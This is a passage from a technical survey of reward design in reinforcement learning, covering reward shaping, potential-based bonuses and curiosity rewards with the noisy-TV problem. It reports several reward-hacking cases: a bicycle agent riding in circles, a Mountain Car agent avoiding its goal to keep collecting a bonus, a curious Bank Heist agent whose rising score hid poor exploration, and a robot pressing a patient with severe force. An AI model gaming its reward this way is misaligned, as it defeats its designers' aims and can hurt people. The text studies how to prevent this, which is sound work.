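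A second experiment used 107 reward functions and four learners: Q-learning, DDQN (a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network), and A2C and PPO, which adjust a neural network's policy directly. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. A value of 0.1 means the rankings put about 55% of pairs in the same order.

| Change | Rank correlation |
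|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 0.13 |
| PPO to DDQN | −0.04 |
| A2C to DDQN | −0.01 |
| A2C to Q-learning | −0.08 |
| DDQN to Q-learning | −0.06 |

So a reward's performance with one learner barely predicted its performance with another. The highest figure is for PPO and A2C, which learn in similar ways. They were also the only learners to share a best reward, which was the plain objective.

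Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Over ten runs, one reward averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible million. When Booth and colleagues ran the same test another 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still large gap. Errors of this size in ten-run averages pull any rank correlation towards zero.

One example from Booth and colleagues bears directly on capability because it compares agents that look different distances ahead. The reward was 0.1 when the animal was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. Over 1,000 runs, the average score was about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, which gives an effective horizon of 5 steps, and about 13,000 with 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100. A likely reason is that the agent with the longer horizon needs more time to learn. If its estimates start at zero, constant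 penalties of −1 drag them down towards −100, compared with −5 for the other agent, and until they settle, the agent keeps preferring whatever it has tried least. Booth and colleagues picked this reward because the difference was so large, so it isn't typical. In most of their comparisons, neither learner is clearly more capable.

### How people design rewards

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, a learner and its settings for the same task. All the available learners could solve it with the plain objective, but 97% of the participants added something to the reward. They tried about four reward functions each.

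Of the 22 participants who tried more than one reward and ended with one that was correct for at least the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it. Booth and colleagues count a reward as overfitted if one the participant had discarded beat it by at least 20,000 points with one or more of three standard learners. This criterion is fairly loose, since if someone tried four rewards, such a gap had about nine opportunities to arise by chance. Some gaps were very large, though. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031.

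53% of the participants made a more basic mistake: in some layouts, even a perfect learner would not have done the task under their final reward. They had usually rated how good each state was and forgotten that rewards add up. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever. With a weak learner, a mistake like this could go unnoticed.

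Booth and colleagues recommend keeping the designer's objective separate from the agent's reward, and tuning only the agent's reward, like any other setting of the learner. Knox, Allievi and colleagues gave similar advice in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), after reviewing 19 papers on self-driving cars. In 13 of them, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. If the objective and the reward are separate, a designer who upgrades the learner knows to revisit the reward.

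### Language models as reward designers

Language models now automate much of this trial and error. A model writes several reward functions as code, a learner trains on each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published methods of this kind on 21 simulated control tasks, most of them with robots. Nearly all the methods trained 40 policies per search. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, such as how much history to show the model, and only four clearly helped across tasks and methods. Features that looked useful in one set-up often made little difference in another, much as Booth and colleagues had found for rewards.

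The revisions did not bring the rewards closer to the tasks' original rewards. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distance between the revised and original rewards was 0.2 to 0.3, and it rose slightly over five rounds. For comparison, the distance for random rewards is about 0.65. A reward's distance from the original also did not predict how well the trained policy performed. This fits the view that a good reward for a particular learner need not resemble the designer's own.

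For several of the robot-arm tasks, the researchers deliberately used a modest learner, PPO with its default settings. They explain that a stronger learner solves some of these tasks with almost any reasonable reward, which would hide the differences between rewards. If so, careful tuning matters less as learners improve, just as the bird in the worm world stopped needing its bonus. But the study used the same learner for every candidate reward in a given task, so it doesn't test whether a reward written for a weak learner hinders a strong one.

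### Retuning the reward while the agent runs

One way to keep a reward suited to its learner is the retuning method that Sorg and colleagues tested in the worm world, called policy gradient for reward design. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $\theta$, and each step of the agent's life goes as follows:

1. The agent plans to its usual depth with the current weights, which gives a score $Q(a)$ for each action.
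2. It picks an action at random, with a probability $\mu(a)$ that is proportional to $e^{\tau Q(a)}$. With a large $\tau$ it nearly always takes the best-scoring action.
3. It carries out the action and receives the designer's reward $r$.
4. It works out how a small change in each weight would have changed the probability of that action, and adds the result to a fading record of earlier ones: $z \leftarrow \beta z + \nabla_\theta\, \mu(a)/\mu(a)$.
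5. It adjusts the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r z - \lambda\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment and $\lambda$ keeps the weights from growing without limit.

If the bird eats a worm soon after turning left, the weights that made it turn left become larger. The fourth step takes less computation than one might expect, because it uses the same tree of future states as the planning and can be done alongside it.

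The method can require a lot of experience. In one test, Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a map that left out the walls. The bird's reward had a separate weight for every combination of situation and action, which is enough to cancel any error in the map. Agents of every planning depth eventually reached the best possible return, but they took more than ten times as long as agents with a correct map, and the deeper they planned, the longer they took.

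Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights settle, typically at a local optimum, meaning a point from which no small change helps. The proof requires adjustments that shrink towards zero over time. That is awkward for an agent whose abilities improve late in life, since by then the weights would barely move. (The experiments used adjustments of constant size, which avoids this problem but lies outside the proof.)

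The restriction to local optima would matter in the fishing grid because an agent that has learned to eat worms and avoid fish almost never catches a fish. Its experience therefore gives no sign that a different reward would be better. The designer could also change the reward too late to benefit from a longer life. An agent might have eaten worms for 25,000 steps when the designer extends its life by another 25,000. If learning to fish still takes it about 12,000 steps, it faces much the same choice as an agent with a lifetime of 25,000, for which worms are better.

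### Choosing among several rewards

More recent methods avoid some of these problems by training several agents at once. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of candidate rewards, which a language model can write, and sets up a separate policy for each. In every round it selects one candidate, trains its policy a little further, scores that policy on the designer's objective, and updates its estimate of how promising the candidate is. Promising candidates get more training, and the policy with the highest objective score is returned at the end. Given the same amount of experience on simulated robot tasks, ORSO's results were on average 56% better than those of methods such as Eureka, which trains on every candidate for equally long. ORSO also matched rewards written by experts with up to eight times less computing.

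The main risk is dropping a candidate that starts slowly. Zhang and colleagues guarantee that their algorithm does nearly as well as the best candidate would alone, but they assume that this candidate's total earnings are at least as high as any other's at every point in training. This assumption fails in the fishing grid, where the bait reward is ahead for the first 25,000 steps. Some selection rules explore enough to find a candidate that pulls ahead late, but they use more training on poor candidates.

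Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use a single agent and adjust the weight of a designer's hints relative to the objective. An inner loop trains the agent on a blend of the two, and an outer loop adjusts the blend according to how well the trained agent does on the objective alone. The outer loop can reduce the weight of harmful hints to zero. It can also compensate for biases in the learning algorithm, so the blend is again tuned to a particular learner. The formal treatment assumes that the inner loop runs until the agent stops improving, so it doesn't cover cases where learning time is short.

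A system by Wang and colleagues comes closest to adjusting the reward as the learner's ability grows. In this system, a "teacher" program changes the weights of the extra rewards as a "student" program improves (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). It did better than hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and on a real off-road vehicle. According to Bahrpeyma, some methods adjust an extra reward according to measured results and others guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but none in the review does both. Bahrpeyma adds that the field has no general account of how fast a reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

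All these methods need some measure of the objective. Policy gradient for reward design needs it at every step, while Zhang and colleagues need a score only after each round of training. *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization* (2026) uses summaries of overall performance, from which a separate agent chooses a few weights. A designer who added a bonus because the objective rarely gives feedback, as in chess, will have little information for retuning it.

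A model that watches videos of the agent can replace the score if success is easy to see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a search guided by such a model did better than all but one of the earlier methods that had access to the score. Two of the researchers also rated videos, and their ratings of task completion correlated with the score at 0.78 for robot arms but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients, where success may depend on how hard the robot presses. One robot did well on a task that involved scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

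## Rewards for progress: the bicycle that rode in circles

A designer can keep a bonus useful by retuning it whenever the agent changes. To set the bonus only once, the designer needs one that stays harmless as the agent improves. There is a mathematical method for constructing such bonuses, and it explains several known failures of extra rewards, including one with a simulated bicycle. In this section, capability means learning time for agents that learn, such as the bicycle's rider, and lookahead for agents that plan.

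### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, gave a learning program two tasks, balancing on a bicycle and then balancing while riding to a goal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), described the first task for Danish readers. At each time step, the program received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over.

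In one run, none of the first 151 attempts got further than seven metres. Later the program managed 30 to 40 metres at a time. Across 40 runs, it fell an average of about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, at which point Randløv stopped the training.

Learning to balance doesn't teach a program where to ride, so for the second task Randløv and Alstrøm added a bonus for heading towards the goal. The first version of this bonus had no penalty for heading away from the goal, and the program learned to ride in circles.

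Suppose, for example, that the bonus is 0.01 for every metre the bicycle moves closer to a goal 300 metres away, and that it rides in a circle 30 metres across. On each lap it gets 30 metres closer, which earns 0.3, and then 30 metres further away, which carries no penalty. Riding straight to the goal earns a total bonus of 3, the same as ten laps. Unless the discount is steep or the reward for arriving is large, an agent that can stay upright does better by circling.

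One lap of that circle is about 94 metres, so a beginner that falls after seven metres, or even 40, cannot complete it. A beginner can collect the bonus only by setting off in roughly the right direction, as the designer wants. The agent can exploit the loophole only once it can balance. The bicycle fits the general claim in this respect, but nobody had tuned the bonus to suit a beginner. It was just a flawed reward, and tests on a beginner would not have revealed the flaw.

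### Why a loop should earn nothing

The obvious repair is to charge the bicycle for every metre it loses, so that a full lap adds up to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, known as its potential, and pays the agent for the discounted change:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

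The potential might be higher the closer the agent is to the goal, or it might rise each time the agent completes a subgoal. Along a path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every state in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters it and a minus sign when the agent leaves it, so the two terms cancel. Without discounting, a path that returns to its starting point earns exactly nothing. With discounting, a loop leaves a small remainder, $(\gamma^T - 1)\,\Phi(s_0)$, but an agent cannot build it up by going round for ever. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded, and the total becomes $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. For every policy $\pi$, then,

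$$V_{R_O + F}(\pi) = V_{R_O}(\pi) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All policies lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change. The pair of rewards therefore passes Skalse and colleagues' strict test for unhackability, which compares all policies. An agent within 0.1 of the best possible return under the shaped reward is also within 0.1 of the best possible return under the objective.

The proof requires the potential to depend only on the state and the bonus to use the agent's own discount factor $\gamma$. States that end an episode must also have a potential of zero, because otherwise the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ remains and depends on where and when the agent stops. For example, a maze might have two equally distant exits, one with a reward of 1 and a potential of 0, and the other with a reward of 0.8 and a potential of 0.5. The agent will choose the worse exit because its reward and potential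 add up to about 1.3.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if a bonus is not a difference of potentials, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. A designer who knows enough about the environment may still use such a bonus safely. In the seven-cell corridor, for example, a bonus of 0.3 for entering cell 3 is not a difference of potentials, because the agent loses nothing when it leaves. A bonus of 0.01 in the same place is not one either, but it does no harm to an agent that can see the goal from cell 4.

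A bonus that cancels out can still help an agent learn. For a Q-learning agent, it has the same effect as starting the table of estimates at the potentials instead of at zero. The agent begins with a rough idea of which states are good, and experience then overwrites it.

### The corridor with a potential

The bonus of 0.3 guided a planner with a lookahead of 3 but trapped one with a lookahead of 4. The designer could replace it with a potential of 0.1 times the cell number, except in cell 6, the goal, where the episode ends and the potential must be zero. Sorg and colleagues proved that a potential works just like a leaf score, so a planner with a lookahead of $H$ ranks plans by the objective reward they collect plus $0.99^H$ times the potential of the cell where they end.

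If the goal is beyond the planner's lookahead, no plan collects any objective reward, and the best plan is the one that ends furthest to the right. The only such plan is to move right at every step. If the goal is within the lookahead, walking straight there is worth at least $0.99^5$, or about 0.95. A plan that stops short ends in cell 5 at best, which is worth less than 0.5, and a detour delays the goal without earning anything extra. So a planner with a lookahead of 1 or more reaches the goal in six moves.

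Setting each cell's score to its true value also gave six moves at every depth, but the designer had to know those values. Here it is enough to know the direction of the goal and keep the step to at most 0.2 per cell.

A step of 10 per cell does not. From cell 5, a planner with a lookahead of 1 compares entering the goal, which is worth 1, with stepping back to cell 4, which is worth 0.99 × 40, or 39.6, so it turns back every time. A planner must look at least 390 steps ahead before it will step from cell 5 into the goal. The theorem still holds, because it concerns the full sum of future rewards, and a planner with unlimited lookahead still walks straight to the goal. A short-sighted planner cuts that sum off partway, possibly before a large potential has cancelled. This harm disappears as lookahead grows, whereas the bonus in cell 3 became harmful as lookahead grew.

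### Helping a weak agent or sparing a strong one

Restricting the choice to potential-based rewards has a price. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of such rewards and $\mathcal{R}$ a larger set that includes them, then for an agent of capability $c$

$$\max_{R \in \mathcal{P}} J(R, c) \;\le\; \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} J(R, c)$$

For an unlimited agent, every reward in $\mathcal{P}$ is as good as the objective, but many rewards in $\mathcal{R}$ are much worse. The designer can choose from $\mathcal{R}$, the larger set, to help the present agent as much as possible, or from $\mathcal{P}$ to ensure that the bonus will be harmless to an unlimited agent.

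Restricting rewards to potentials does not reduce the performance of a planner whose only weakness is a short lookahead, but it does for one that relies on samples of possible futures. In the random mazes, Sorg and colleagues tuned both the potentials and the unrestricted rewards for each planner, and the unrestricted rewards did better.

These planners make mistakes while planning that a potential cannot correct. A planner that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overrate its options. One that averages over sample paths includes the bad moves it tried early on, so a few paths that end in a pit can make a good route look poor. Sorg concluded that for some agents even the best potential-based reward falls short of the best reward overall.

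The far-sighted bird that cannot see the worm is a more extreme case. The theorem applies to the bird's faulty model just as it would to the real grid. Any potential based on what the bird currently observes would therefore leave its plans unchanged, so it could neither help nor harm a far-sighted planner like this one. The recency bonus, by contrast, helped the bird a great deal.

A designer who can revise the reward after each upgrade has little reason to give up the extra performance. A potential makes more sense for an agent that will keep improving unsupervised, though the corridor with 10 per cell shows that it needs testing at intermediate capability levels.

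### Attaching the potential to what the agent knows

A potential could help the bird if it took into account where the bird has already searched. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) lets the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced. It uses a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which a state is a pair $(s, h)$ of the agent's physical state $s$ and its history $h$, the full record of its observations, actions and rewards. As the history grows, the agent revises its belief about which world it is in.

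In this larger process a learning algorithm is a policy. Exploring is a move like any other, and it leads to a state in which the agent knows more. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food, but one time in ten a neighbouring bush is better. Going to look takes energy and delays the next meal. A caterpillar that gives enough weight to the future should look anyway, because it can stay if the bush is better and otherwise return to the weed for good. One that cares mostly about its next meal should stay on the weed, even though one time in ten it will never find the best food. The best learning algorithm therefore does not always end up with the best policy.

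Write $V^*(s,h)$ for what the best possible learner can expect to earn from state $s$ with history $h$, and $h_0$ for the history at the very start. This value splits into two parts:

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

The value of information is how much the agent's experience improves its prospects. Searching an empty part of a maze has value because it narrows down where the reward can be. Watching flips of a coin already known to be fair has none. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth to a learner with no experience. It is high near a known goal and low at the edge of an icy cliff.

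Many familiar bonuses are rough substitutes for one of these values. Novelty, prediction error and information gain substitute for the value of information, and a bonus for approaching the goal substitutes for the value of opportunity. In an earlier version of the paper, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) explain that common learning algorithms need help with information in particular because at each step they act as if their current beliefs would never change, so they give no weight to what an action might teach them. A bonus misleads the agent when it is a poor estimate of the true value, as a reward for prediction error is with the coin.

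### Two guarantees

When the potential $\phi$ is a function of the history, the bonus is $\gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$, and the terms cancel as before. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the learning algorithm that earns the most shaped reward also earns the most true reward, and that no other form of bonus guarantees this in every setting. The result matters most in meta-learning, where an outer program repeatedly adjusts an inner learning program to improve its learning.

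Most agents are instead trained with a single learning algorithm that should end up with a good policy. For them, the guarantee also requires that the potential never fall during training and that it have an upper limit. Such a potential can make only a finite number of jumps larger than any given $\varepsilon$. After the last of these jumps, the choice of policy changes the total bonus by less than $\varepsilon$, so the best policy by the shaped reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best by the true reward.

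This guarantee sets no time limit for the potential to level off. In a large world the potential might still be rising when training ends, and until it levels off the bonus can distort the agent's choices. Earlier work had also considered potentials that depend on history. One method took back the whole bonus at the end of each episode, which Lidayan and colleagues consider a mistake for bonuses based on information, because the agent keeps what it has learned.

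### Slot machines, levers and a car in a valley

Lidayan and colleagues tested the meta-learning guarantee on pairs of slot machines. One machine in each pair pays out nine times in ten, and the other pays out one time in ten. The inner program has ten pulls and isn't told which machine is which. Early in training, it switches between them too much. To correct this, the researchers added a bonus based on how often it pulled the first machine that had paid out, and gave that bonus only to the outer program.

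The outer program found the best strategy sooner with the count as a potential than without any bonus. When the count was a plain bonus instead, the outer program settled on an inner program that kept pulling the first machine to pay out, no matter what happened afterwards. If that inner program chooses at random until its first payout, it will keep pulling the poor machine in one run out of ten.

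In a second test, one of 100 levers gave a reward of 10 per pull and the others gave nothing. The potential was the number $n$ of different levers tried so far, and the discount factor was 0.9. The bonus is $0.9(n+1) - n$ for a new lever and $0.9n - n$ for an old one, so the immediate bonus is always 0.9 higher for a new lever. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull brings a bonus of −10, so the bonus no longer affects its choice. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without one and still settled on the lever that gave the reward.

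For comparison, other agents received a bonus of ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls, a measure of how varied those pulls were. They never stopped switching between the rewarded lever and the others. Pulling ten different levers in turn gives a bonus of about 23 per pull (with natural logarithms), more than twice what the rewarded lever gives.

The third test, Mountain Car, is a standard problem in which a car at the bottom of a valley has to reach a flag on one of the slopes. The engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car must first climb the opposite slope to build up speed. It loses 1 point per time step until it arrives or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO agents with three bonuses, all based on the car's distance from the lowest point:

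| Bonus | Early in training | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Current distance, paid directly | the car gets further up the slopes | the car avoids the flag |
| Current distance, as an ordinary potential | no help | no harm |
| Greatest distance so far, as a potential on the history | the car gets further, sooner | the car reaches the flag, and sooner than without a bonus |

The direct bonus is a rare example of a fixed reward that becomes harmful as a single agent improves. At first it led the car up the slopes, which is a step towards the flag. Later the agent learned to collect the bonus for as long as possible, which meant not reaching the flag, because that would have ended the episode.

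The ordinary potential probably failed because the car has to roll back down to gain speed, and it loses reward for every metre it rolls back. A potential based on the car's history avoided much of the trade-off between help and harmlessness here, because a record of the greatest distance doesn't fall when the car rolls back. The researchers smoothed this record over time because the car sometimes broke it by luck before it could reach that distance reliably.

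It would not do so for the bird that cannot see the worm and has to keep patrolling all its life. A potential that never falls and has an upper limit must eventually stop rewarding new patrols, even if the bird's model has not improved.

Some bonuses don't fit the required form without changes. Prediction error, for example, can rise and fall indefinitely, so Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting it into two potentials. The first is an ordinary potential equal to a fixed model's error in each state, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar places. The second is the best accuracy that the agent's own model has so far reached on a fixed set of examples. The designer can replace the fixed model and the examples from time to time, but only between episodes. An agent that sat watching a coin would soon stop earning the accuracy bonus because its predictions could not improve, and it could not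 build up the other bonus by staying where it was.

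## The noisy TV: curiosity about things that cannot be predicted

An agent rewarded for prediction error stops earning reward from something once it can predict it, and then moves on. If something in its world is random, like the tossed coin, the agent can keep earning reward from it indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent that stays in front of a television showing static. In this section, capability mainly means model accuracy, although lookahead and power over the environment also matter.

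### From 1991 to a maze with a television

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward for curiosity. It soon became clear that random environments could trap an agent with this reward, and in another paper that year Schmidhuber suggested rewarding the agent when its errors shrink over time.

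Interest in the plain version revived in 2017 with a method for applying it to images. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) then tested it in 54 simulated environments, most of them video games, usually with no other reward. The agents did surprisingly well. The researchers saw no sign of noise trapping the agents in the games, so they had to build an environment to demonstrate the problem.

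The experiment used a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. When this was its only reward, the agent never found the goal. With an added bonus for prediction error, it typically learned to get there every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent a new action that switched the television to a random channel.

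Predicting raw images works badly because small, irrelevant details can dominate the error. Burda and colleagues therefore had the agent condense each image into a short list of numbers, called features, and predict those. They compared two kinds of features. Random features come from a neural network with fixed random weights. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. Things the agent cannot affect are of little use for inferring its action, so this second network should ignore a television that flickers by itself. But this television changes when the agent acts, so its picture helps the network infer the action.

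The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, though with enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. An agent without the bonus never found the goal, so the bonus was still worth having in this maze, even with the television.

The experiment changed the agent's surroundings and, by adding an action, its power over them. It shows that a bonus that suits an agent with four actions may suit it much less well with a fifth. It doesn't test whether better models make the problem worse, because it didn't vary how well the agent could model the world.

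### Why better modelling can make it worse

Burda and colleagues point out that even a perfect model makes larger prediction errors on more random events, so the agent seeks out the most random events it can find.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a standard result from statistics to split the error into parts. Let $o$ be what the agent observes, $m$ the true average of what it could have observed, and $\hat{o}$ its prediction. The prediction depends on the experience the agent happens to have had, and $\bar{o}$ is its average over all the experience it might have had. The expected squared error is then

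$$\mathbb{E}\left[(o-\hat{o})^2\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(o-m)^2\right]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar{o}-m)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{o}-\bar{o})^2\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

More experience reduces the variance. Bias remains because the model is too simple or learns badly, and a better model reduces it. The agent cannot reduce the noise. A curious agent should look for places with high variance, where more experience will help, but it observes only the total prediction error.

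Suppose an agent always goes wherever its prediction error is highest. Its error in a certain room starts at 8 and halves every 100 visits, while its error at the television stays at 1. After $n$ visits the room's error is $8 \times 2^{-n/100}$, which falls to 1 after 300 visits. From then on the television has the higher error, so the agent stays there. An agent that learns ten times as fast reaches this point after 30 visits.

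At that point both agents know the room equally well, so the faster learner has lost nothing if the designer only wants knowledge of the room. It does worse if the room contains something that takes luck to find. If each visit has a 1% chance of revealing a hidden door to the goal, the slow learner has a 95% chance of finding the door before it turns to the television, and the fast learner has only a 26% chance.

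If the television's error had been 10, both agents would have gone there from the start. If other unfamiliar rooms had been within reach, each giving a reward of 8 at first, both would have explored those before settling at the television. Faster learning causes trouble when the noise gives less reward than a new place but more than a familiar one, and the agent is running out of new places.

A common training technique may make the problem worse. Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much its total varied, to keep the bonus on a steady scale as the agent learns. As the learnable errors shrink, this divisor would tend to shrink too, increasing the television's share of the reward.

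In some environments, stronger curious learners do better than weaker ones. Burda and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous copies of the game Super Mario Bros. used to train an agent from 128 to 2,048. With more copies, the agent explored much more of the game and discovered 11 levels.

Another of their experiments shows how skill can lead an agent to noise it would otherwise never have met. A single curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong and learned to keep the ball in play for longer and longer. Eventually its rallies lasted long enough to reach a limit in the software, which a weaker player's would not have done. The background then began to change colour at random, the game stopped responding to the agent, and its play collapsed.

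### Events that only look random

The same problem can occur without any randomness if the agent's model predicts poorly. Burda and colleagues list three causes: a learning method that works badly, a model that is too simple, and information hidden from the agent.

For example, a box might contain a ball every second time the agent opens it. An agent that remembers the last time can predict the next one perfectly, but one with no memory can do no better than predict one half. Its squared error is then 0.25 every time, the same as for a fair coin, so it could keep opening the box forever. In the formula above, this error counts as bias, so an agent with a better model would soon stop opening the box. The bird in the dark room had a similar weakness, which is why it did best with a penalty for errors.

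Better modelling therefore removes false traps like the box, but it also makes real noise more attractive compared with everything else. Which effect is larger depends on what the world contains.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a trap of this kind in Bank Heist, an Atari game in which the player drives through mazes and robs banks. Each time the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks appear in new places. An agent driven only by curiosity kept leaving and returning while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the banks' new positions or the explosions. Atari games are largely deterministic, so a model with access to the game's hidden workings might have predicted both.

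The agent's score rose while it did this, because banks sometimes reappeared directly under the car. But the agent covered much less of the maze. A designer who looked only at the score would have thought curiosity was working well.

### What planning adds

A planner with a model of its world can head for a distant television if it looks far enough ahead. Suppose the television is ten steps away and gives a reward of 1 per step once the agent is there, while the agent's current room gives 0.5 per step and walking gives nothing. Without discounting, the agent leaves when its lookahead exceeds 20 steps. With a lookahead of 15, staying is worth 7.5 and going is worth 5, so it stays. At 30, the values are 15 and 20, so it leaves.

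An agent that does not plan can also learn to approach the television from a distance, but only after several visits, just as the fishing agent had to catch several fish to learn its route. Longer lookahead also helps by letting the agent head for distant unfamiliar rooms, which at first give more reward than the television.

The main experiments on noise do not show how much lookahead matters. Burda and colleagues' agents do not plan. The agents in *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) learn how to act from sequences imagined by a learned model of the world, but these sequences are 15 steps long in every experiment. A direct test would vary the amount of lookahead while keeping the bonus and the model the same, in worlds with and without a television.

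### Rewarding progress instead of error

Schmidhuber's own remedy, now usually called learning progress, is to reward a fall in the error. The television's error does not fall, so it pays nothing. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, built a version of this for agents that see images, prompted by a study of how people explore. It works as follows:

1. The agent updates its model of the world at regular intervals.
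2. A second network learns how large the errors of the previous version of the model were, for each situation and action.
3. After each step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the error that the second network predicts for the old model, minus the logarithm of the error that the current model actually made.

In the room from the earlier example, each halving of the error lowers its logarithm by 0.69. If the agent updates its model after every visit, it receives a reward of about 0.007 per visit, and the agent that learns ten times as fast receives about 0.07. The television gives an average reward of zero. The faster learner therefore has more reason to stay in the room under this reward, whereas it left sooner when the reward was plain prediction error.

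A drawback of the logarithm is that it rewards a fall in error from 0.002 to 0.001 as much as a fall from 8 to 4. An agent could keep refining its model of a trivial room for as long as the error kept shrinking by a similar proportion.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. This is weaker than the monotone relationship they describe, because the agent could still earn a large reward for a step from which it learns very little. They also assume that the noise has a simple bell-shaped distribution.

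In the first test, the model received pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress reward for both kinds of pair fell to zero within about 150 steps. In a 3D maze with 2,176 possible states, agents with this reward visited an average of 1,434 states when one wall showed random static, and 1,340 when taking no action displayed a random photograph. Both averages were the highest of any method tested. On three Atari games, adding noise changed the score by between −4.7% and +0.3%.

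The agent now has to track how good its model was in the past as well as how good it is now. It can also give up too early. If the error in a room stayed at 8 for the first 50 visits before it began to fall, the agent would get no reward for those visits and would have no more reason to stay there than at the television. A faster learner would get through this period sooner.

*GRIMGEP* (Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer, 2020) measures progress by region instead of step by step. The agent sets itself goals, which are images it tries to bring about. It groups the images it has seen into clusters and records how well it has reached the goals in each cluster. A cluster's score is the absolute difference between the agent's average success in the older and recent halves of that record. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 gives a score of 0.4, and so does a fall from 0.6 to 0.2, which sends the agent back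 to practise something it is forgetting.

This requires a good way of grouping images. Kovač and colleagues used a network that other researchers had already trained to recognise objects, which restricts the method to realistic scenes. If a cluster mixed the television with things the agent could learn about, its score would be misleading. The score also ignores the sign of changes in success, so chance ups and downs add up instead of cancelling out, and a noisy cluster keeps a score above zero. A longer record reduces that score but makes the agent slower to notice real progress.

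### Disagreement among models

Another remedy is to train several models on the same experience, each from a different random starting point, and to reward the agent where their predictions differ. If $f_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ out of $M$, and $\bar{f}$ is their average, the reward is

$$r_{\text{disagreement}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\left(f_k - \bar{f}\right)^2$$

The models make different predictions in an unfamiliar room because they have trained on little data from it. Once they have trained on enough data from the television, they should all predict the same average picture. For example, five models of a fair coin might predict heads with probabilities 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Their disagreement, measured as the variance of these predictions, is 0.0002, while their mean squared prediction error is about 0.25.

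The agent needs enough computing power for several models, and enough experience of the noise for those models to agree on its average. Until then, the noise itself can produce disagreement. If the models all have the same structure, they may also agree on the same wrong prediction, which leaves the agent no reason to investigate. In terms of the earlier formula, disagreement measures variance and ignores both bias and noise. That protects a weak agent from the box with the ball, but it also means the agent gets no reward for discovering that its models are too simple.

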